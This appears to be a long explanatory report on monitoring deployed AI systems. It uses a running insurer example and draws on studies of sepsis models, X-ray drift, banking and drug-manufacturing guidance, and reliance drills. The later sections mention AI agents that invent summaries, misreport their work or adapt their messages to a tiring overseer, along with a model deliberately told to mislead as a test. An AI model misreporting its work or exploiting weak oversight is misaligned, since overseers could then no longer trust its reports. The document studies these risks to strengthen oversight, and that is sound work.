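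If the error rate jumps to 10%, the daily sample of 50 will contain about five wrong claims. A gambler who starts on that day will have about £14 after one day, £200 after two and £2,800 after three. But a gambler who has been playing for months will already have lost nearly everything on the days when the error rate was low, and will need a long time to recover. The version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test that allows for changing error rates has the same weakness, because it uses the average error since deployment. After 200 days at 2%, the error rate would have to stay at 10% for another 120 days to push that average above 5%, even if the insurer measured the average perfectly.

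The solution is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them succeeds. False alarms will then eventually occur, as with a control chart, but the insurer can limit their frequency. If each new gambler has to reach £365, false alarms will come at least 365 days apart on average. The jump to 10% would still usually trigger an alarm on about the third day of samples. Larger jumps are easier to find. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the error rate rises more.

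Human assessments are expensive, so the insurer may want a second AI model to assess the other 450 claims. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine human and model assessments in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose the second model's assessments differ from the system's decisions on 6% of the 9,000 claims that nobody has checked. On 1,000 claims that people have checked, they differ on 5.8%, but people find only 2.3% of the decisions wrong. The second model therefore overstates the error rate by 3.5 percentage points, and subtracting this from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 2.5% for the unchecked claims. The basic version of the method also uses this estimate for the system as a whole. The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, although a poor model makes it less precise.

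The combined method raised alarms only modestly sooner than human answers alone. Zhang and colleagues used one human answer for every 15 cases without one. In a test with images that became steadily noisier, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and human answers alone at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. A more accurate second model shortened the delay further. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many organisations would find too high, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

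### What a sample without errors proves

If the insurer checks 150 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 2%. A system with a 2% error rate would have a just under 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of getting all 150 right. More generally, zero errors in n cases puts the upper limit at about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Medical researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for instance, calculated that no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

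The rule assumes that the checker would recognise any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they are reassured that it found none. If the insurer's assessors catch only a third of the errors, as the doctors did with faulty draft messages, finding no errors in 150 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

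The insurer must also choose the sample size in advance, because if it keeps checking until it gets 150 clean claims in a row, it will get them eventually. With a true error rate of 2%, this takes about 1,000 checks on average, or 20 days at 50 a day.

Sampling is impractical for very rare errors. To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the insurer needs 3,000 checks that find no errors, which is 60 days' work. To show that a £1 million mistake occurs less than once a year, it would need about 550,000 such checks, which means checking every claim for three years. A hard limit on large payments, or a person who reviews them, makes more sense for these errors.

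### A fault that leaves the denial rate unchanged

Suppose an update makes the system wrongly deny 20 more valid claims a day and wrongly approve 20 more that it should deny. Added to its usual ten daily errors, these raise the error rate from 2% to 10%, but the system still denies 50 claims a day.

The daily chart and the CUSUM will never detect this fault, except by a false alarm, however much data they use, because the quantity they measure hasn't changed. The hard limits won't catch it if the payments are of ordinary size. Checks for input drift won't catch it either, because the claims are the same as before and only the model has changed.

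The insurer might find the fault by charting denial rates separately for smaller groups of claims. If the system has started to deny windscreen claims and approve suspicious theft claims, the denial rate will rise for windscreens and fall for thefts, and the charts could reveal this. They won't reveal errors that are spread evenly across the groups.

A second model could reveal the fault by disagreeing with the system more often, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Two models from the same provider, or trained on the same past decisions, might well make the same ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitoring without knowing any of the true answers depends on assumptions that are hard to validate. In their image test, a method of this kind failed to raise any alarm.

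The random sample of 50 finds the fault because it measures errors directly. The expected number of wrong decisions in the sample rises from one a day to five, and the betting test would usually raise an alarm on about the third day. The insurer could speed this up by checking more of the denials. At least 20 of the 50 daily denials are now wrong, so a random 25 of them would contain about ten mistakes. The insurer would also have to keep checking approvals, although only about one in 20 of those is wrong.

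This assumes that the correct answers arrive quickly. If they take 30 days, the system will make 1,200 additional wrong decisions before the insurer gets its first evidence. Sequential tests can use late answers correctly, but they can't shorten the delay. For a fault like this one, a rough second assessment within a day or two may be more useful than a perfect one a month later.

### Free text and agent actions

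Denials are easy to count, but many AI systems write letters or carry out tasks, and a letter has no expected value to compare it with. The insurer can still check some properties of every letter automatically. The simplest is format, which covers whether the letter contains the claim number, the reason for the decision and the customer's right to appeal, and whether the amount matches the record.

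Software can also check whether cited sources exist. If a letter cites clause 14.3, the software can look for that clause in the customer's version of the policy and confirm that any quoted words appear in it. A similar check on the final document could have stopped the Florida court filing with invented authorities. But a real clause may be irrelevant to the claim, and detecting that requires a person or system that understands both.

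For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a hard limit is a list of permitted actions. The insurer's agent might be allowed to read files, ask customers for photographs and make payments up to £2,000, but not to change bank details. The limits have to cover sequences as well as single steps, because two payments of £1,900 on the same claim would each pass a £2,000 limit. The insurer can also chart how often the agent attempts a forbidden action, how many steps it takes and how many tasks it abandons. A jump in blocked attempts is worth investigating even if the software stopped every one.

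To assess meaning, organisations increasingly use a second language model as a judge. It might score whether each letter states the policy correctly. Its scores are easy to plot on a control chart, but they are only as good as the judge, so people have to label a sample of the same letters to measure its catch rate and false alarm rate. The share of letters it flags is then

false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × true error rate.

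Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* applies it to a tapeworm infection. Suppose 2% of the insurer's 500 daily letters misstate the policy, and the judge catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. It will flag about 32 letters a day, or 6.5%, and about three quarters of those will be correct.

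The insurer can work backwards from 6.5% to the true error rate of 2%, but the result depends heavily on knowing the judge's false alarm rate. If the insurer believes that rate is 6% when it is really 5%, the estimate drops to 0.7%. To measure the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to confirm that about 1,800 letters are correct and count how many of them the judge flags. A judge is therefore better at detecting a change in the error rate than at measuring it. If the true error rate rose to 10%, the number of flagged letters would rise noticeably, from about 32 to about 62 a day.

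The judge can change too, for example when its provider updates the model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes how an AI tool that writes medical notes might start leaving out follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. Only clinicians who read the notes would notice. The paper proposes random audits by clinicians, with a CUSUM on how often they disagree with the judge. An alarm could mean that the judge, the system or the mix of patients has changed, so the investigation has to cover all three and the scoring instructions. Switching off a suspect judge could let unsafe outputs through, so the organisation should test its fallback before the system goes live.

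## What output monitoring has caught and missed in practice

The calculations above assume that the correct answers become available, that the data is reported honestly and that somebody responds to an alarm. Three separate questions therefore matter in any real case: whether the monitoring detected a change, how long it took and whether anyone acted on it. Medical researchers have tested detection fairly thoroughly, though mostly on old data. They have measured delays less often, and the evidence on action is little more than anecdote.

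### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells medical-records software to US hospitals, and one of its products scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals had good reason to want early warning. But hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

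The best-known outside test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model came from the University of Michigan in 2021. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. The model scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5, and this was well below what the company had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one.

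The test detected the problem, but slowly. The Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, and the results appeared more than a year and a half after the last of those stays. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which learns from each hospital's own records instead of using fixed coefficients as the first did. It is hard to tell whether the criticism prompted the release.

The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. It still raised many alerts, and only a small share were correct. This can happen even with a high AUC because sepsis is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 80% of them and 15% of the others, it will raise about 183 alerts, of which 40 are correct.

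Many studies judge the model by each patient's highest score during the stay. That score may come hours after a doctor has started antibiotics, so a study can count it as a success even if it warned no one. To find out whether the alerts help, a hospital has to record when each one appeared and what the staff already knew.

### Alerts that change the outcome

Monitoring such a model continuously is harder than testing it once, because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of these cases. Only 20 of the 100 then deteriorate, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%.

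Now the model gets worse, and only 30 of the patients it flags would deteriorate without early treatment. The doctors stop trusting it and stop treating early, so all 30 deteriorate. The measured figure rises from 20% to 30%, and a control chart would show an improvement.

The hospital could count only untreated patients, but these mostly have low scores and reveal little about how the model handles high-risk patients. In 2022, the biostatistician Jean Feng and colleagues showed that a CUSUM can still work under certain assumptions, for example that doctors choose whom to treat using only information that the monitor also has. In their simulations, doctors who trusted the model too much could delay the discovery that it had deteriorated.

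The insurer is in a better position because an assessor can decide a random claim again on the facts as they stood at the time of the first decision. Nothing the handler did afterwards changes whether the rust was there before the policy began.

### Drift detectors and chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, treated the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. They used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 findings. The detector that was generally most sensitive converted each image into a list of numbers, appended the model's 14 outputs to the list, and compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones.

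The model's average AUC hardly changed when the first wave arrived, but the drift detector flagged the change and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because the detector compared 30-day windows separated by a 30-day gap. Collecting enough images also took longer early in the pandemic, when fewer patients came to hospital.

The flat AUC doesn't show that the model was safe to use. The model had no category for COVID-19, and the "correct" answers came from a program that searched radiologists' reports for the same 14 findings. The model could therefore miss a case of the new disease without affecting the performance figures. The insurer would have the same difficulty with a type of fraud its assessors had never heard of.

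Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by adding extra patients of one kind to a sample. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector detected the change when they replaced 40% of a normal sample with men. With 500 images, it did not reliably detect even a 50% replacement. It was far more sensitive to some groups than others, and needed only a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35 but a 30% replacement with patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they worry that such a detector would protect some groups of patients better than others. At 500 claims a day, the insurer would need eight days to collect 4,000 claims, whereas a small clinic might need months to collect as many images.

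Their work also suggests a use for drift detection in organisations that already check samples. Suppose an insurer checks 90 car claims and 10 van claims every month, because claims once came in that proportion, and the system gets 1% of car claims and 10% of van claims wrong. The insurer would estimate an overall error rate of 1.9%. If vans later make up 90% of claims, the true error rate rises to 9.1%, but the insurer's estimate stays at 1.9%. A simple random sample of all claims avoids this problem. An insurer with fixed quotas could use a drift alarm to learn when to change them.

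Kore and colleagues ran the detector on past data, so nobody acted on these alarms. They say that hospitals need guidance on what to do after an alarm, and that no trustworthy automatic method yet identifies the cause of drift.

A detector can also react to changes that don't matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal numbers that two X-ray models compute from each image, while keeping the models' outputs practically identical. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

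They then distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. But the internal signals predicted the drop in the accuracy of the models' probabilities no better than a guess based on the average. The best predictor was how far the average predicted probability had moved. For two other measures of performance, one of the internal signals ranked best, so which signal to monitor depends on which kind of deterioration would do harm.

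The distortions were artificial, and neither model met the quality threshold the researchers had set in advance. The researchers disclosed this and limited their claims to what the monitors respond to.

US device regulators have not settled these questions either. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request placed no new duty on manufacturers.

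### Banking

Banks have monitored statistical models for longer than most organisations. From 2011, US supervisors asked banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to carry out ongoing monitoring, which meant confirming that a model still worked as intended as products, customers and markets changed. They also asked for outcomes analysis, a comparison of the model's predictions with what happened, for example by back-testing it on a period that the developers had not used to build it.

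A bank might predict that 3% of 2,000 new loans will default within a year. If 90 default instead of the expected 60, the difference is almost four standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the bank has to wait a year to find out and may make thousands more loans in the meantime. It also can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

SR 11-7 also told banks to analyse overrides. If staff often overrode a model, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed work, the guidance suggested. This treats the approval checkpoint as a source of data about the system. An insurer whose handlers keep reversing refusals of windscreen claims should fix how the system treats those claims rather than rely on handlers to correct them.

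On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced this guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the rescinded documents. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) expects the new text to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to its notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) describes the approach as risk-based in its parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

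The FDIC says the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). According to KPMG, supervisors will criticise a bank only if they link insufficient risk management to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

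A bank that monitors its models badly therefore risks criticism mainly after something else has gone wrong. Banking guidance also describes what a bank should do but provides little evidence on whether monitoring works. Outsiders could judge the effect only if supervisors published how many faults banks found, how late they found them and with what result.

### Medicines manufacturing

The proposed European rules on AI in medicines factories would be more specific. *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, is a draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The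 European Medicines Agency had said in February that it expected a final version by the end of the year.

For models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft asks manufacturers to:

- monitor the model's performance regularly against defined measures;
- check regularly whether the inputs still fall within the range for which they tested the model, with defined measures of drift;
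- detect any unauthorised change to the tested model, which could also catch a mistake like the insurer's mistyped threshold if the setting forms part of it;
- show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

The last requirement is unusually demanding, because a factory can meet it only if it knows how well its people performed before. Few users of approval checkpoints could supply that figure. But the draft doesn't define "regularly" or specify how large a drift should raise an alarm or how quickly anyone must respond.

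It also lets a manufacturer test a model less if an operator makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then monitor that operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, considers monitoring the operator harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

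The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing this exclusion and arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss possible safeguards.

Bhandari's article also gives the clearest account of monitoring that led to action. A client of his used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, and the client's quality team approved every rating. During a periodic review, he and the client compared the ratings by site and saw that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave a low rating when it did not find words such as "sterile". Some of those incidents should have been rated high-risk.

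Here monitoring found a fault that approval had missed, but only after a few months of results. The client then required a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it hasn't learned from. This is one consultant's recollection of an unnamed client, with no figures, and consultants seldom write about reviews that found nothing. The case also suggests that the client could have prevented the fault without months of ratings, because a list of permitted sites would have blocked the tool on its first day at the packaging plant.

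### Human review as something to validate

Such faults can go unnoticed at more points when an AI agent carries out a long task. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for validating agents in drug development. They drew on 113 sources and interviews with 18 specialists. They work mostly at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for other companies.

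VITAL rates a system's risk before giving any credit for human review. The organisation gives the system a score for autonomy, from 1 for looking up text to 10 for a system that changes its own behaviour over time. It then multiplies this by factors for how hard the actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how much they could affect patients:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact.

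The first two factors range from 1 to 1.5 and the last from 1 to 3. A tool that ranks hospitals for a trial gets 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, which is moderate. One that weighs competing trial designs gets 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which is very high. The insurer would have to replace patient impact with harm to customers. If it scored its system 7 for carrying out approved actions and set each factor at 1.25, the result would be 13.7, which is high, whether or not a handler approves each claim.

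Human review comes afterwards, and the organisation must show that it works. Burugupalli and colleagues regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. A reviewer who sees only the agent's final ranking of hospitals can reject an absurd ranking, but can't tell that the agent failed to retrieve a hospital's current capacity. An approval step too early in the task doesn't cover the agent's later actions.

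This is a better way to treat an approval checkpoint than assuming that it lowers the risk, but Burugupalli and colleagues call the factors illustrative. When they tried a narrower set, three of their four example systems dropped by one risk category. They also say that they have not yet established how well VITAL performs. They plan a 12-to-18-month evaluation on three to five systems, which may measure the share of failures, specified in advance, that the validation detects. VITAL shows what a company could check, but until that evaluation is done, there is no evidence that the checks find more faults than current practice.

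Burugupalli and colleagues report that the FDA and EMA's 2026 principles for AI in drug development support monitoring deployed systems and controlling changes to them. But they find that existing guidance seldom explains how to reconstruct what an agent did between receiving a task and producing a result.

### A trial site that looks normal

Monitoring can also fail because the data is wrong. *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* (Ballerini, 2026) describes a trial of a rare-disease treatment in which an AI system compares the participating hospitals. One site reports unusually few side effects, and the system rates it as performing well. But the site has changed investigators, and its overworked staff are failing to record patients' symptoms. A human reviewer who knows this recognises the low figure as a warning and orders an audit.

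Ballerini describes what a system "might show" and names no trial, so the case is not evidence of how often this happens or how often reviewers notice. The mechanism is realistic, though, and a monitor could miss it. If five patients each have a side effect every two months on average, a site should report 2.5 a month. By chance alone, an honest site would report one or none in about 29% of months. A site that records fewer than half of its side effects would therefore look ordinary for a long time.

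More data would help if the other sites reported honestly, but not if staff were overworked everywhere, because the expected rate would then also be too low. The remedy in Ballerini's example is to compare the reports with patients' original records. An insurer that relied on appeals to count wrongful refusals would need a similar check, since appeals might fall because decisions had improved or because the appeals form had been removed from the website.

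Ballerini uses the case to argue for human oversight, and it supports having people who know the sites. But her reviewer succeeds by comparing sites and looking at outside evidence. Someone who approved each side-effect report as it arrived would miss the side effects that nobody reported.

### The elusion test in legal document review

In large lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents. Software often selects which of a million files lawyers should review, and the legal team sets aside the rest. To estimate what the software missed, lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

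Suppose the team finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. At that rate, the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents, so the team found 80,000 of about 89,000, or 90%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 84% and 94%.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the team finds 500 relevant documents and discards 990,000 documents that include another 500 relevant ones, the elusion rate is only 0.05%, but the software has missed half of the relevant documents. A random sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain no relevant ones about 47% of the time. The team should report the share of relevant documents found, with its margin of error, alongside the elusion rate.

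The test suits this work because the set of documents does not change. The team can run it before handing anything over and, if the result is poor, lower the software's cut-off and search again. Acting on the result is therefore easier than in a hospital, where the patients have already gone home. The test still depends on lawyers recognising relevant documents. The insurer could do the equivalent by examining a random sample of the claims its fraud check let through, repeating this regularly because new claims arrive every day.

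### Monitoring compared with approval

None of these studies directly compares monitoring with case-by-case approval. The one at the packaging plant comes closest, since both controls covered the same ratings and only one revealed the fault. But it is a single case, and nobody counted the individual mistakes the quality team may have corrected.

A fair comparison has to include periods when the system fails. While the insurer's system works normally, sampling 50 claims a day prevents almost no errors, whereas the reviewer removes about one a day overall. This advantage can reverse when the system breaks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the system makes 50 wrong decisions a day. With sampling alone, all 50 take effect, and if correct answers arrive promptly, the alarm is raised on about the third day, after 150 wrong decisions. If the insurer then suspends the system, the errors stop.

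A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions would leave about 25 wrong decisions a day. That is half as many, but they continue until somebody realises the system has broken. After six days the total passes 150, which is worse than with sampling. In the heart-sound study, only one physician in eight said without prompting that the AI had deteriorated, so it may take longer than six days for anyone to notice.

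But if correct answers take 30 days to arrive, 1,650 wrong decisions will take effect before the alarm, and approval remains the better control for more than two months. To find out which control does less harm, researchers would need to introduce the same faults under both and record how long reviewers take to report them and how long managers take to switch the system off after an alarm.

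## How to test whether reviewers are paying attention

The comparison between approval and monitoring depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which we have so far assumed to be 60%. An insurer would have to measure its own rate. It can do this directly by planting errors in the queue and counting how many the handlers catch. It can also look for indirect signs of inattention, such as very short reviews or very few overrides. These are easy to collect because claims software usually records them already, but each can have causes other than inattention.

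### Indirect signs of inattention

Mitchell and colleagues list three signs that an overseer's attention may be fading. First, reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to get longer when the work becomes more complex. Second, the reviewer disagrees with the system less and less. Third, the reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Victor Yocco's UXmatters article *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that people should accept an AI system's confident outputs more often than its doubtful ones, and that complacency has set in if they accept both at the same rate. An organisation can also compare its reviewers with one another.

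| Sign | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation | How the sign can look healthy when nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter | The handler has learned where to look | The handler leaves claims open while doing something else |
| Override rate | Close to zero | The system is nearly always right | The handler rejects an occasional claim at random |
| Requests for evidence | The handler opens few photographs | The claims are simple | The handler opens every photograph without studying it |
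| Acceptance by AI confidence | The same at every confidence level | The confidence scores are uninformative | The handler reads only the confidence score |
| Differences between reviewers | One handler overrides far less than the others | That handler makes fewer false alarms | All the handlers are equally careless |

Even a perfect handler would have a near-zero override rate if the insurer's system improved until only one decision in 1,000 was wrong. That handler would override one claim every two days on average, while a handler who read nothing would override none. After six days without an override, the insurer could begin to doubt that the handler was perfect, since a perfect one would have only a 5% chance of such a run. But the insurer could do this calculation only if it already knew the error rate from some other source.

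A higher override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is paying attention either. A handler who rejects every fiftieth claim without reading it has an override rate of 2%, which matches the original system's error rate, but catches only about 2% of the errors.

A reviewer can also notice an error and approve it anyway. Coney, the consultant who recommends planted errors to banks, argues in a paper on private equity that professionals may detect an autonomous system's errors and still not override it. UXmatters quotes a user who thought a price looked high but decided he was probably wrong because the system seemed confident. Telling him to concentrate harder would not have fixed the problem, because he was already paying attention.

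Comparing handlers removes some of the uncertainty, but only if the insurer assigns claims at random. Suppose five handlers share the queue and each sees 500 claims a week, about ten of them wrongly decided. Four handlers override about 11 claims each and the fifth overrides two. Chance would give a particular handler such a low count only about once in 900 weeks, so she really does work differently. But she isn't necessarily worse. If each of the others catches six errors and overturns five correct decisions, they each leave nine wrong decisions, while she leaves eight if both of her overrides are right.

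Some AI systems only flag problems for people to investigate. For these, Coney's *AI-generated ESG reports are a greenwashing scandal in the making* suggests that investors ask a private equity firm how long its staff take to resolve a flag and what share of flags they dismiss without investigation. A high dismissal rate alone does not show inattention. Most of the letters that the insurer's AI judge flags are correct, so a careful reviewer would also dismiss most of the flags.

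All these signs become less useful once reviewers know that a manager is judging them by the numbers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Mitchell and colleagues raise as an objection to their own proposals. If the insurer sets a minimum of 45 seconds per claim, reviewers will keep claims open for 45 seconds whether or not they are reading them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to assess performance. UXmatters recommends giving the figures to the people who design the review process, as evidence that it needs changing, rather than using them to rate individuals. Indirect signs are probably best used to decide where to run direct tests.

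### The reliance drill, step by step

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, set out a procedure for directly testing whether people over-rely on AI. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. In a reliance drill, testers temporarily make a real AI system worse to see whether its user follows the bad advice. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

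A handler who accepts a planted error has failed the test, but by this definition she isn't over-reliant if she would have made the same error unaided. To tell the difference, the insurer would have to give handlers similar claims without the system's recommendation. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a handler who doesn't understand the policy needs teaching, no matter how much she trusts the system.

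The first step is to choose an error to plant in the AI's output. It should make the AI's answer worse than the one the reviewer would have reached alone, but not be so obvious that everybody notices it. Where any mistake counts as failure, a small error is enough. Where speed also matters, a fast answer that is slightly wrong may still be better than a slow one that is right, so managers have to decide how much inaccuracy outweighs the time saved. If they can't, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity and asking whether the organisation can tolerate the worst ones that reviewers miss.

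The tester can plant an error by editing an output by hand or by instructing the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues used the second method with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI language model, on an exam question about a breathless patient with an unusual heart sound. The model typically gave the right answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When they told it to be convincingly wrong, it diagnosed a narrowed valve and added a short, plausible reason.

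The organisation first assesses the risk of the drill. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, while a drill in a separate test environment is the safest. Hunter and colleagues would choose based on how confident the organisation is that it can stop the drill before anyone gets hurt. They would never run a live drill in nuclear command. The case for the test environment is stronger when time is short, decisions are irreversible or other safeguards are lacking. A hospital might let a manager pick moments that avoid emergencies, or allow some doctors to suspend all drills. The insurer can test live more easily because delaying a payment by an hour does little harm.

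Their worked example of the drill involves doctors who send patients emails drafted by AI, much like those in Biro's experiment. The model inserts a small but medically important mistake in about one email in 1,000. The software prevents doctors from sending any email during the drill, and if a doctor tries to send the faulty one, the investigators flag that doctor as potentially over-reliant.

The word "potentially" is necessary because a single missed error is very weak evidence that a reviewer is inattentive. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would meet a planted error about once every 20 working days, or 12 times a year. Even if she catches 90% of them, she has a 72% chance of missing at least one during the year.

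Next, the organisation checks for collateral harm. It urgently needs to find and correct anything a user did because of the faulty advice. Slower effects are harder to see. Staff may become anxious that the next task is a trick, start using AI tools the organisation doesn't monitor, or begin rejecting good advice (under-reliance). Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill, partly to explain that the AI can also spot things they would miss.

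The last step is to correct over-reliance on the AI. A user who misses an error gets a warning, and one who keeps missing errors takes a course on habits such as using checklists. If many users miss errors, the organisation should suspect a problem with the process rather than the users. It might add safeguards, show more of the AI's reasoning or, in extreme cases, stop using the AI.

This last step has the weakest support. The experiments on warnings and explanations found modest or mixed benefits, so an insurer could measure its problem accurately and still not know how to fix it. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The trial would show whether the feedback reduced over-reliance and whether it made students so suspicious that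 their overall scores fell. They report no results from it.

### Canaries and proposals for banks

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, move to other work or be retrained. They consider detecting inattention alone only an indirect aid to the reviewer's judgment, since it helps only if it leads to action.

A single miss is a poor trigger because it will mostly be due to chance. An alert handler who catches 60% of ordinary errors misses 40% of them, and misses two in a row 16% of the time. Missed blatant errors are a better trigger. If an alert handler catches 95% of them, she will miss two in a row only once in 400 pairs, while somebody who has stopped reading will miss both every time. The insurer could use blatant errors to detect handlers who have stopped reading and realistic ones to estimate the catch rate,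 and should keep the two results separate.

Canaries can also test an AI agent. A tester might ask the agent to summarise a deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log. A more speculative proposal is to track whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. This might mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight, but a developer could also have changed its writing style that month.

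American Banker reports several proposals from Coney, most of which the organisation would carry out. A bank would periodically insert errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers caught them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. It would also audit past outputs for real errors that reviewers missed and work out why each one had seemed acceptable. Team members would take turns reviewing, and each week one person would act as the "AI skeptic" and look for cases where verification failed. Outside experts would also review some outputs, because they haven't had time to get used to the system.

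The audit and the skeptic complement planted errors because they find real mistakes, which the bank can copy for later tests. The skeptic's catch rate is a poor estimate of other reviewers' rates, because she spends the week looking for mistakes. Outside experts may be less complacent than the regular staff, but they may also know less about the bank's customers.

Coney would also ask reviewers how confident they are before and after they verify an output. High confidence with low accuracy would reveal complacency. Averaging over all cases makes this test work badly. A handler at the insurer who approves everything unread can truthfully report 98% confidence and will be right 98% of the time. The confidence ratings become informative only when the insurer looks at the wrong decisions separately. If handlers were as sure about the planted errors they accepted as about the correct decisions,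 their confidence would not help find mistakes.

These are a consultant's recommendations, and American Banker doesn't cite any test of them. Coney also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his firm advises investment companies on AI and builds systems for them, according to Arizent's *Leigh Coney*.

### Difficulty, frequency and secrecy

Planted errors should be about as hard to notice as real ones if the test is meant to estimate the catch rate. Adding a zero to a £1,240 payment makes the test too easy. Using a model to make the errors as convincing as possible may make it too hard, since ordinary errors aren't attempts to deceive. The safest source is the insurer's own past errors, especially those found in its random samples. Appeals are a poorer source because they miss wrongful payments and any refusal the customer didn't contest.

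Planting more errors gives the insurer more results but makes the queue less realistic. With four a day, it gets 20 results a week, and the share of wrong decisions in the queue rises from 2% to about 2.8%. With 40 a day, it gets 200 results a week, but more than 9% of the queue is wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the handlers might do much better that week than in a normal one. The insurer could instead collect 200 results by planting four a day for ten weeks, which keeps the job realistic, but the average could hide a recent decline.

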